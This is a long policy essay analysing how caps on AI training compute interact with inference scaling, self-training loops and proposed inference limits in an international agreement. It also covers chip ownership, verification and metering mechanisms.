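These figures show where the chips are, which may differ from who can use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and they operate data centres in many countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the top American cloud companies. That is about half of China's share by location, and part of the difference may be smuggled chips missing from the ownership count.

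*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities on a state's territory from those of companies headquartered there, and points out that neither establishes government control. A government that hosts an American data centre can tax it, inspect it and perhaps seize it in a crisis, but it would still need the model weights, the software that runs the cluster, and replacement parts, all of which the owner or the owner's government could withhold.

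The Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, but they depend on foreign chips and largely on foreign companies. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, on an earlier set of American export rules, described how Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had needed a US licence for each shipment of chips to the United Arab Emirates. Washington could therefore decide how large the country's fleet was. The region's location adds to the risk. Epoch AI expected a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz to slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may take more interest in such sites.

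A state can also rent capacity outside its borders. American export controls generally let Chinese customers use cloud computing abroad, subject to some screening, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes this capacity in its count. But the owner can see how much the customer uses and can end the contract. A state is unlikely to want to rely on rented American chips for its most sensitive work, though they might work well for translation or customer service.

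### A few hard problems or a whole economy

Suppose a government has 500 problems a year important enough to justify a thousand times the usual inference, or 50 billion tokens each. Together they would take 2.5 × 10^13 tokens. The example fleet could finish them in less than a day, or in about 50 days at the most pessimistic rate in the earlier table. A fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish them in about eight days at the simple rate. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, that many H100s would cost around $310 million, which many medium-sized states could afford.

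For this kind of work, a small fleet is often enough if the base model can solve the problems at all. Ord concludes from this that someone who needs only a few answers, for example about how to obtain chemical or biological weapons, could get them from a wider range of models by using more inference on each answer.

Serving a whole economy would take far more compute. If 50 million office workers each gave an agent one 50-million-token task a day, the work would require about 7.7 million H100-equivalents, which only the United States has. If the state's model needed 100 times as much inference to match a frontier model, the requirement would rise to 770 million, almost 40 times the world's stock.

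Current demand suggests that such heavy use is plausible. Epoch AI calculates that Meta's employees use about 1 million output tokens each per day, and that Apple's allowance for some of its engineers would buy 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, all the programmers who use AI daily would together need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce only 500 million per second at the longest context length. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, although these are rough estimates that mix large and small models.

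At Meta's rate, the example fleet could serve about 20 million workers with short requests or 500,000 with long ones. With a hundredfold inference penalty, those numbers would fall to 200,000 and 5,000. A capped state that used extra inference to make up for a weaker model would have to choose which ministries, companies or laboratories received it, and everyone else would use the model at its ordinary level.

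### Who gains from a cap that leaves inference free

If training were capped, the states with the most chips could still run more copies of a model or use more inference on each task, so they would keep an advantage that states with small fleets could not match.

A larger fleet increases the number of tasks a state can run much more than it improves the results. With the same model, the United States could do about seven times as many tasks a day as China and 150 times as many as a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each state instead used its whole fleet on the same number of tasks, and every tenfold increase in inference added 10 percentage points to the success rate, the United States would be about 9 points ahead of China and 22 points ahead of the smaller state. Those leads would shrink if the success rate levelled off or the work had to be done in sequence.

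The models would also differ in practice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3, was 6–7 months behind the best closed models. A state without a leading developer would start from that lower level and have fewer chips to make up the difference.

The United States would thus have a fairly good reason to accept a cap on training that left inference unrestricted. It would give up a lead in training that might have kept growing, but keep its lead in inference. It would have much less reason to accept limits on inference, because they would reduce the value of its largest asset in AI.

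China's choice is harder. A cap would stop the United States from turning more chips into larger models, which is probably the American advantage China would most like to end. But if the agreement also held chip production near replacement level, as the MIRI draft would allow, China would have to accept roughly a tenth of the world's compute for as long as the agreement lasted. It might want to build most of its 2030 target before signing, or ask for an exception that let it catch up. The United States would see either as an attempt to use the agreement to gain an advantage.

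Most other states would give up little under a ban on billion-dollar training runs, because they were not going to carry them out. The frontier would stop moving away from them, and they could use heavy inference on a short list of national problems. They would still depend on American or Chinese data centres for everyday services, and a freeze on chip production would make that dependence harder to escape. They would therefore have good reason to ask for guaranteed access to chips or serving capacity in return for joining. The MIRI draft would threaten states that stay out with the loss of chip supplies, which would weigh most on the Gulf states and others that have built their plans around imported hardware.

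## Could the state use its inference to train a better model under the cap?

A state that makes up for a weaker model with extra inference has to run that extra inference on every task. It could instead use that inference once to produce training data, then train the model to give the better answers directly. This is Ord's second argument about inference and training caps, and Ruiloba Portilla thinks it may be the more worrying of the two.

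### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a state starts with gpt-oss-120b and a million problems whose answers a program can check. One cycle could work like this:

1. The model attempts each problem 64 times, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. This step is called amplification, because 64 attempts and a checker solve more problems than one attempt does.
2. The program checks the attempts, and the state keeps one correct solution to each problem the model has solved.
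3. The state trains the model on these solutions, which makes it more likely to solve such problems at the first attempt. This step is called distillation.
4. The state repeats the process with the new model, ideally on harder problems.

The amplification can also come from longer reasoning. In Ord's example, a model reasons at length before answering, and the developer trains a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning.

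Repeating the cycle helps most if it brings new problems within reach. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly fail all 64 attempts in one cycle. If that cycle raises its chance to one in 100, 64 attempts in the next cycle will produce a solution nearly half the time. But if training helps only with problems the model already solves occasionally, the loop soon runs out of new solutions to learn from.

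### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

Google DeepMind used this process in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network started with random weights. For any position, the network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. The program searched ahead by calling the network thousands of times. With this search, the program played much better than the network alone. It played against itself, and after every 25,000 games DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the winner of each game.

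Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 cycles by Ord's calculation. By then, according to his Forethought essay, the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search.

Even in this very favourable case, distillation did not remove the need for inference, and the final network still depended heavily on search. Its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is about the level of a human professional. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

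Other researchers found the same idea independently in 2017 and called it expert iteration. Developers of theorem provers have since adopted it, because they can use a proof checker to determine exactly which attempts to keep. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) started with 1.78 million mathematical statements written in the formal language Lean. In each of eight rounds, a model wrote proofs, Lean checked them, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on all the proofs collected so far.

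The final model proved 57.6% of the problems in a standard test with 32 attempts each. The best earlier open prover of this type reached only 54.9% with 3,200 attempts, so it would have needed more than 100 times as many attempts to match the final model. The gain also depended on models outside the training loop. The earlier prover supplied the proofs for the first round, and other language models translated most of the problems into Lean.

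### What a cycle costs

In the example with gpt-oss-120b, the model generates 6.4 × 10^11 tokens at about 10^10 FLOP each, which takes 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the model solves half the problems, the state trains on 5 × 10^9 tokens at 3 × 10^10 FLOP each, which takes 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP. In that case, generating the data takes about 43 times as much compute as training on it.

More generally, suppose the model makes k attempts at each problem, all of similar length, and the state keeps one solution to a share s of the problems. If it trains on each solution once, the ratio of generation to training is

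k / (3s)

Lin and colleagues made 16 attempts per statement and eventually proved about half of their newly translated statements, which implies that generation should take about 11 times as much compute as one pass through the training data. The measured ratio was 8, since generation took 384 chip-hours (64 H100s for six hours) and each training pass took 48 (4 H100s for twelve hours). Checking the proofs took another ten hours on 8,000 ordinary processors.

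The state would not have to repeat this computation for every task. Without the training, 64 attempts at a new task would take 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP. If the trained model did equally well with one attempt, the task would take 10^14 FLOP, and the savings would equal the compute used for the whole cycle after about a million tasks, roughly the number of practice problems. A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 30% of peak speed could finish the cycle in under four minutes.

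The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same split between a compute-heavy model that explores and a distilled one that answers quickly. This would help a capped state most with everyday services, where extra inference on every request would take too much compute.

### How much of the improvement carries over

The saving depends on whether the trained model matches the amplified one. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (October 2026), Sick, Hoyer and colleagues tested self-training on a small Google model with no human-written problems. Given only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", the model wrote its own questions and worked answers. During training, one copy of the model received only the question, while a second copy, also given the worked answer, guided it token by token.

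When the model answered without reasoning first, training raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 37.5% to 47.7%. But the untrained model scored 69.9% when allowed to reason, so the gain from training was only about a third of the gain from reasoning. When the trained model could also reason, it scored just 1.2 points higher than the untrained model with reasoning. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge".

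*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method but gave the guiding copy verified solutions to 14,717 problems. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model this way in its non-reasoning mode raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 19.5% to 66.0%, slightly above the 62.1% the original model scored in its reasoning mode.

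But the average answer also grew from about 3,900 tokens to 17,600, almost as long as in reasoning mode. The model had learned to reason at length, so a state would save little compute on each task. On a 12-billion-parameter Google model, though, the same method raised accuracy from 56.2% to 63.6% with no real change in answer length.

### How long the gains last

Three experiments measured gains over several rounds of training. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had a model judge its own answers to logic puzzles and learn from those judgements. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a model to write short text-editing programs and used an exact checker to select its training data. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, trained agents on simulated household tasks,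 using summaries of the agents' earlier runs as guidance.

| Experiment | Round 1 (points) | Round 2 (points) | Round 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, logic puzzles | +9.7 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Strozzi, easier programs | +7.2 | +1.9 | Not tested |
| Strozzi, harder programs | +5.1 | +2.8 | Not tested |
| Jin and colleagues, existing method | +9.7 | −5.0 | −20.3 |
| Jin and colleagues, improved method | +13.8 | +2.6 | +5.0 |

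Most of the gain came in the first round. With the existing method, the household agents ended up worse than they started. Jin and colleagues found that each round of training also weakened the model's ability to use the summaries that guide the next round. Their improved method preserved this ability, and the agents kept improving for all three rounds. So the collapse was avoidable, but three rounds are too few to show how long the improvement would last.

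Qi and colleagues reached 53.2% accuracy when they used the true answers for checking in the second round, compared with 43.3% when they used the model's own judgements. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) explains self-improvement by the gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. In one of its experiments, a small model became worse at judging answers during training, until its judgements were less accurate than its solutions.

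A state could also use some of its permitted training to improve the verifier. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model revised its answers using a verifier's feedback. The answers soon stopped improving when the verifier was untrained, but training it let them keep improving for more than 20 rounds and reach up to twice the final accuracy.

But Strozzi's gains shrank as the number of attempts increased, even with an exact checker. With 8 attempts at each of the easier tasks, his trained model solved 53% and the original solved 46%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 61.5% and the original solved 68%. Training had made known kinds of solution more common at the expense of rarer ones. A state making thousands of attempts at a few hard problems might therefore do better with the original model, and could use the trained one for routine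 work.

Strozzi tested only one small model for two rounds, and he cites work in which much longer reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve problems it had never solved before. Results in formal mathematics are also more encouraging. Lin and colleagues' prover still led the earlier one by 64.7% to 58.5% at 25,600 attempts, although this compares two separately trained provers. In *BFS-Prover* (2025), the proofs the system found tended to get longer from round to round, as one would expect if it were learning to prove harder theorems.

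Its successor, described in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL...* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), did run into plateaus. The researchers ran about ten million proof searches in each round. When progress stopped, they had the best model prove all the earlier problems again, kept only the most useful steps, and trained a fresh model on them from a general checkpoint. The new model did worse at first and then passed the old peak. This is the best evidence that a loop can continue for dozens of rounds, but this loop needed an exact checker and about three million formal problems.

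In other studies, the returns usually fell sooner. *OptProver* (2026) found its largest gain in the first round of theorem proving and smaller gains afterwards. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which trained a model to repair faulty workflows, the first round raised the number of successful repairs from 10 to 21 out of 48. The researchers stopped after the third round produced only two more than the second.

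### Signs that developers already use the loop

Ruiloba Portilla finds that the preconditions for the loop are in place, because smaller, longer-trained models and falling inference prices are making it cheap to produce large amounts of good reasoning to train on. He finds no direct evidence of the loop. I think these trends are only weak evidence that developers use it, because developers would also want small, cheap models to serve customers.

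In October 2025, Ord wrote that developers had not yet visibly succeeded with this method on language models, though he mentioned reports that OpenAI had used runs of o1 to train o3. Ordinary reinforcement learning is already closely similar, since the model learns from its own checked attempts. It is unknown whether repeated cycles on a large general model would keep adding new abilities. The experiments described here can't answer that question because they used models of at most 32 billion parameters and narrow sets of tasks.

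### What the cap counts

How much a training cap restrains this loop depends on which computation the cap counts. The table applies three possible rules to the gpt-oss-120b example, using the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

| What the rule counts | FLOP counted per cycle | Cycles allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Each training run separately | 1.5 × 10^20 | No limit |
| All the training runs together | 1.5 × 10^20 | About 670 |
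| All the training runs and the inference that produced their data | 6.6 × 10^21 | 15 |

Fifteen cycles would be enough to get most of the gain in experiments like Strozzi's. Counting data generation matters more when tasks are long. If the state used 10,000 agent tasks, with 64 attempts of 10 million tokens each, a cycle would take about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the limit would allow only one cycle, compared with about 67 if the rule counted only training.

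Read literally, the MIRI draft's definition of a training run would exclude generating data beforehand on a serving cluster, because that step does not change the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts during training, so this inference would more plausibly count. Two methods with similar results could therefore use very different shares of the same limit.

Ord reads the European Union's AI Act as counting inference used during training toward its training threshold. But oversight begins only once a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could repeat the cycle internally for some time without outside scrutiny. Under an agreement that prohibited large runs and had inspectors on site, oversight would not depend on a release.

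A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training a new model from scratch limits the amount of training but not the quality of the data. Ord suggests using inference to write better training text or to filter out poor documents. A 10-billion-parameter model would need about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to read and judge 100 trillion tokens, twice the cap. If the cap did not count this inference, a state with many chips could get a better model from the same training run than a state with few, though Ord does not estimate how much better.

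Counting the inference would be hard when the data came from ordinary use. A program or proof that the model wrote for a user last year could become a training example today. The rule would need either records of how much computation produced each example or a standard amount to count for model-written data. Anthony Aguirre's proposal for full accounting addresses this problem, and would have inspectors examine the earlier inference as well as the training run.

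## Could an agreement limit inference as well?

A cap on training leaves a state free to run as much inference as its chips allow. The drafters of an agreement could cap inference too, lower the training cap to allow for what inference adds, or regulate whoever runs the models. They would have few precedents to copy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the training thresholds of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that none of them places any obligation on inference.

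### Counting everything behind an answer

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, calls for hard limits on running AI as well as on training it. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes starting limits of 10^27 FLOP for all the computation behind any model output and 10^20 FLOP per second for the speed at which a system produces its outputs.

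The accounting starts from an output, such as a report or a program, and works backwards. In the essay's *Appendixes*, Aguirre counts every computation whose result could have changed that output. This includes the model's reasoning, its training and the preparation of its data. If another model wrote some of the data, that model's training counts too. The tracing continues back until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input.

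Suppose a state uses a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to write training examples for gpt-oss-120b. It spends 10^22 FLOP training gpt-oss-120b on them, then 5 × 10^20 FLOP using it to answer one hard question. Under the MIRI draft, only the 10^22 FLOP of training would count. Aguirre would count at least 5.05 × 10^26 FLOP, because he adds the training of the model that wrote the examples and the 5 × 10^24 FLOP that OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b.

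This would stop a state from generating uncounted training data on its serving clusters. It would also cover most repeated sampling. If a program picks the best of a thousand attempts, all thousand count, because any of them could have changed the result.

The 10^27 FLOP cap, however, would hardly restrict the inference a state needs. A task of 50 billion tokens on gpt-oss-120b takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one two-millionth of the cap. Applying the same accounting to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP wouldn't fix this, because OpenAI used five times that much to train gpt-oss-120b, so any inference with the model would exceed the limit. The drafters would have to exempt the computation developers used before the agreement and set a separate limit for inference.

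Tracing the data is also hard. If someone posts a chatbot's answer online unedited, all the compute used to train the chatbot counts towards the total for any model later trained on that page. A small model trained on unedited text from three models that each used as much training compute as Grok 4 would exceed 10^27 FLOP, even if its own training took a millionth of that. The rule needs a minimum amount of AI-written text below which the compute behind it doesn't count, but Aguirre does not propose one.

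### A speed limit for each system

One H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak, so Aguirre's speed limit equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A system running that fast would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to use up the 10^27 FLOP.

The speed limit applies to each system separately, and a large state can run many systems. The United States has enough chips for about 150 systems of this size, and China has enough for about 20. Each system could work on a different problem. Several could also work on the same problem if people revised the results passed between them, because the accounting stops where a person makes a significant change. A team of experts could read the partial results of 150 systems, rewrite the most promising ones and hand them back for the next round.

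It is also unclear what counts as one system. Aguirre's definition is based on cause and effect, so two users' conversations would count as separate systems even if the same data centre served both. But he suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation. By that measure, a data centre with 500,000 H100s would break the limit even if it were answering millions of unrelated questions. Its owner could comply by dividing it into five unconnected clusters, with little effect on users.

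Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects these limits from several plans, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last column of the table applies each speed limit to an American fleet of 15 million H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Equivalent in H100s | Systems the US could run at the limit |
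|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | None | | |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | | |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 100,000 | 150 |

Lowering the speed limit tenfold lets the same fleet run ten times as many systems, so the country's total inference stays the same. Such a limit mainly prevents one very large, closely connected effort. That fits Aguirre's aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence, but it does little to constrain a state working on many problems in parallel.

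An agreement could limit a state's total inference only by limiting the number of chips or the total computation they may do. The MIRI draft, by controlling chip production, would roughly cap each state at the level it had already reached. An equal quota would be much harder to agree on. If every state could keep 1 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to switch off 14 million and China about 1 million. A government that had to cut would probably cut everyday services before work on its short list of hard problems, so the quota would mostly restrict the uses that worry other states least.

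### Lowering the training cap to leave a margin

The drafters could instead leave inference unlimited and assume that states will use a lot of it. If they would accept models as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a normal amount of inference, they would set the training cap below 10^24 FLOP, so that a model trained at the cap could reach that capability only with heavy inference.

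How much lower the cap would have to be depends on how much training a given increase in inference can replace. Under Ord's rule of thumb, M times more inference has the same effect as M^0.7 times more training, so the cap would have to be 10^24 FLOP divided by M^0.7. The costs in the table are scaled down from the estimate of $2.5 million for a run at 10^24 FLOP.

| Extra inference the margin covers | Training cap (FLOP) | Approximate cost of the largest legal run |
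|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | $2.5 million |
| 27 times | 10^23 | $250,000 |
| 100 times | 4 × 10^22 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 times | 8 × 10^21 | $20,000 |

A margin of one order of magnitude therefore covers 27 times more inference, or 10 to 100 times more across Ord's range. A state with a few hundred important problems can easily run a thousand times more. A margin large enough to cover that would put the cap below the level at which the MIRI draft begins to monitor training.

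Lowering the training limit by even one order of magnitude would forbid much harmless work. OpenAI could not have trained gpt-oss-20b, which took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could train a model with 10 billion parameters on only 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that leading models of that time used about 15 trillion. Universities, small companies and governments that want a model for their own language can afford runs costing between $250,000 and $2.5 million, and they would lose the most. The draft's exceptions for uses such as medical technology would help some of them, but each would have to apply.

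The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to fall, because sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks. Keeping the two-year delay that the draft gives at 10^24 FLOP would mean lowering the limit from 16 chips to one or two.

I think the margin's main weakness is that it affects only new models. A state that can keep running gpt-oss-120b, or a much larger closed model, has no need to train one at 10^23 FLOP. The margin would do more to offset better training algorithms, which would let later models get more from each permitted FLOP. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, that progress would use up a tenfold margin in about two years, leaving nothing for inference.

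No single margin would suit every task, either. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, extra inference most helps models of intermediate strength, because a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures when it samples more and a very strong one has little left to gain. A model could be in that middle range for competition mathematics but too weak for long planning tasks, so a margin large enough for the mathematics would be needlessly strict for the planning. Ruiloba Portilla agrees that thresholds should allow for inference gains, but leaves the size of the allowance open.

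### Metering and licensing inference

Aguirre's chapter also describes how chips could enforce a limit themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and work only while it had a valid licence, which would cover a fixed amount of time, computation or tokens. When that ran out, the owner would have to ask a "governor" for more, and the governor could stop the cluster by refusing. By default the governor would be the chip's seller, but the system could require signatures from several parties.

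A week's licence for a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed would cover about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The governor would not need to read prompts or detect whether the chips were training or serving a model. Aguirre argues that such oversight could rely on usage readings alone.

This works only if the governor treats all computation alike. To give a hospital more than a weapons laboratory, the governor would have to identify which was which, and most of the privacy would be lost. States would also have to trust the arrangement with their most important infrastructure. If every Chinese cluster needed an American signature to run, Washington could switch off China's AI services in a crisis, and Beijing could do the same to American clusters if the rule were mutual.

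Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that the technical basis for 15 is already in commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count each customer's tokens, including the hidden ones a model uses to reason. They also limit how many requests a customer may send and can suspend accounts. A government could turn these billing and abuse controls into regulatory ones fairly quickly.

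But these controls work against customers, and a state with its own data centres isn't one. Ansari rated each mechanism against different kinds of adversary:

| Adversary | Adequate mechanisms, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| State acting as a user | 3 |
| State running models on its own servers | 0 |

In the last case, 17 mechanisms were inadequate and three gave partial protection: secure hardware that proves which model is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that reaching commercial scale still requires going through a large platform, but a state working on its own research problems does not need one.

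The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were and agreed exactly on five. The main result doesn't depend on small differences in the ratings, though, because a state that controls the servers also controls the software that counts the tokens.

### Rules for cloud providers, systems and companies

Caputo suggests making cloud companies responsible for reporting a customer to the regulator when the compute used for inference on a model exceeds the compute used to train it by some amount, unless the customer has permission.

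For gpt-oss-120b, that threshold would be about 500 trillion tokens. A government that used 50 billion tokens on each of 500 hard problems would use 25 trillion in total, or 5% of the threshold, so nobody would report it. If 50 million office workers each gave the model one 50-million-token task a day, they would pass 500 trillion in about five hours. The rule would therefore cover ordinary mass use but not a government's few hundred secret projects. Caputo concedes that dangerous uses may not need unusual amounts of computation, and that checking what customers do is more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

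Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, start from a broader problem. In their position paper of June 2026, they argue that rules focused on models become less effective as more capability comes from outside the model. They distinguish three sources:

- Inference gain comes from more computation on each task.
- Systems gain comes from tools and software built around a model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
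- Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

Asset gain matters particularly for agreements between states. A government can combine a model with secret weapons research, and neither the developer nor a foreign inspector can test the result beforehand. Goemans and colleagues say the size of such gains is very hard to estimate, but cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining would have.

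They want developers to stop looking for a model's absolute limit and to ask what someone with given resources could get from it in a given time. They also propose rules for other parts of the supply chain, and acknowledge problems with each:

| What the rules would cover | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The builder of a powerful coding agent tests it before release | Finding the few risky systems among very many |
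| Companies | Extra internal review before a model gets longer reasoning | Little effect on open-weight models, and licences may favour established firms |
| Agents | Identity tags and limits on what an agent may access | Groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of one agent miss |
| Cloud services | Checks on customers, content and unusual computing patterns | Privacy law, cost and confidential workloads |

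Goemans and colleagues think the cloud checks would work best together. A sudden rise in inference means little on its own, but if a classifier also flags the content as dangerous, the provider might have grounds to inspect selected records. They admit that nobody has studied in depth whether this is legally, technically and commercially feasible.

In an agreement between states, who owns the cloud matters more. Countries that rent American chips would be subject to these checks, but the United States and China would largely be checking themselves. Ord notes that California already uses a company's revenue as well as its training compute to decide which developers its AI safety law covers. A revenue test works for businesses but not for a government laboratory, which has no revenue.

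### The Inference Gap

Caparelli Piochi's paper *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies three gaps in rules based on training and proposes a reform for each.

| Gap | Problem | Proposed reform |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold decoupling | A model below the training threshold matches frontier models by using more inference | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget allowed per call, backed by audit logs |
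| Evaluation staleness | Developers test a model at one inference budget, but users run it at a higher one | Developers test dangerous capabilities at the highest budget they will offer |
| Reasoning opacity | Auditors can't see a model's reasoning, or the visible reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer | Developers keep full reasoning records for high-risk uses and show them to auditors |

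The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The example doesn't show how much of R1's strength came from extra inference, because DeepSeek had also trained it with reinforcement learning. R1's training would have exceeded the much lower cap in the MIRI draft.

Caparelli Piochi adds that agents widen all three gaps, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and that their total inference compute can far exceed the model's training compute. The second claim is plausible only across many tasks, because R1 would have to process about 47 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. That is nearly a million tasks of 50 million tokens each.

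Requiring a state to declare its reasoning budget would do little to restrain it. The limit applies to each call, so the state could declare 100,000 tokens and then make a million calls. Caparelli Piochi also intends the rule for models served over the internet, and would ask developers of open-weight models only to publish the information with the model. Reasoning records would reveal more, but no government would willingly show a rival how its model had worked on a military problem.

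Testing at several budgets seems the most useful of the three for an agreement. In AISI's security exercises, the best models could do much longer tasks with more tokens, so testing at a single budget can be misleading. The parties could do this testing before they set the cap, and it doesn't require anyone to monitor ordinary users.

### Intrusion, lost benefits and ageing limits

Rules on inference affect far more people than rules on training, because only a few organisations carry out large training runs, while more than a billion people use AI. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveilling communications, and points out that a single request may involve a user, a provider, a chip maker and a data centre in four different countries. Leicht, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, expects growing political tension between surveillance and the prevention of misuse.

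A limit on each task would also stop useful work. A limit of 100 million tokens per task would have cut off the longest runs on Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, and might stop a long search for a mathematical proof or a new drug. Inspectors could grant exceptions, but they would first have to learn what the work was.

Any fixed limit would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^25 within five years to keep the same capability out of reach. He would let an international agency lower the limits, and concedes that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure of risk. Cheaper hardware is also a problem, because a limit on computing speed would cover ever smaller clusters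 and eventually single chips.

Small clusters matter more for inference than for training. Verification proposals such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) save effort by first excluding hardware that could not support a large training run. An agreement that also limited inference would lose much of this saving. A thousand H100s at 30% of peak would need about a century to reach 10^27 FLOP, but they could run a model with 40 billion active parameters for 50 billion tokens on each of 500 problems in under 80 days.

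Such a cluster is also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can mostly detect undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling at a site of 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site of 100 fits in a shipping container. These estimates rest largely on one study of public satellite images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

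Setting different limits for training and inference requires inspectors to tell the two apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that their computing patterns are distinguishable now but may become less so. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction, because when a model learns from its own checked solutions, nearly all the computation can go into generating them, and that part would look like ordinary serving. Future chips might record their own computations and prove that they had not carried out certain operations, but this technology is still in early design.

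### Rules for training or rules for deployment?

Supporters of training caps can cite Ruiloba Portilla's finding that models with more training scored higher at every token budget. If training limits how far inference can go, a cap on training also limits the best performance anyone can reach. Inspectors can enforce a training cap without reading anyone's prompts.

Ansari replies that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but can't regulate what happens after training. He suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference. That would be a hundredfold reduction in training compute, while the best evidence from deployed models supports roughly a tenfold one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* also argues, more cautiously, that training compute has become a less reliable guide to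 capability, because some kinds of training now yield far more capability per FLOP than others and a model's tools affect what it can do.

Goemans and colleagues accept that base models still limit what inference and tools can achieve, but argue that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best performance stays with the frontier models. This is a good argument for domestic rules on companies and cloud services, which have to deal with many users of modest means. It is a weaker argument for replacing a training cap between states, because Ansari's own ratings show that deployment rules fail against a state with its own servers.

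The case for an agreement between states to limit inference rests instead on the models that already exist, which a training cap wouldn't remove. Before signing, the parties could test whether any of these models could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, by giving them a thousand times the usual inference budget on the tasks the parties fear most. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, an attempt using 50 billion tokens would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 22 minutes if the work could run in parallel. Each attempt would cost roughly $6,000 to $11,000 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed.
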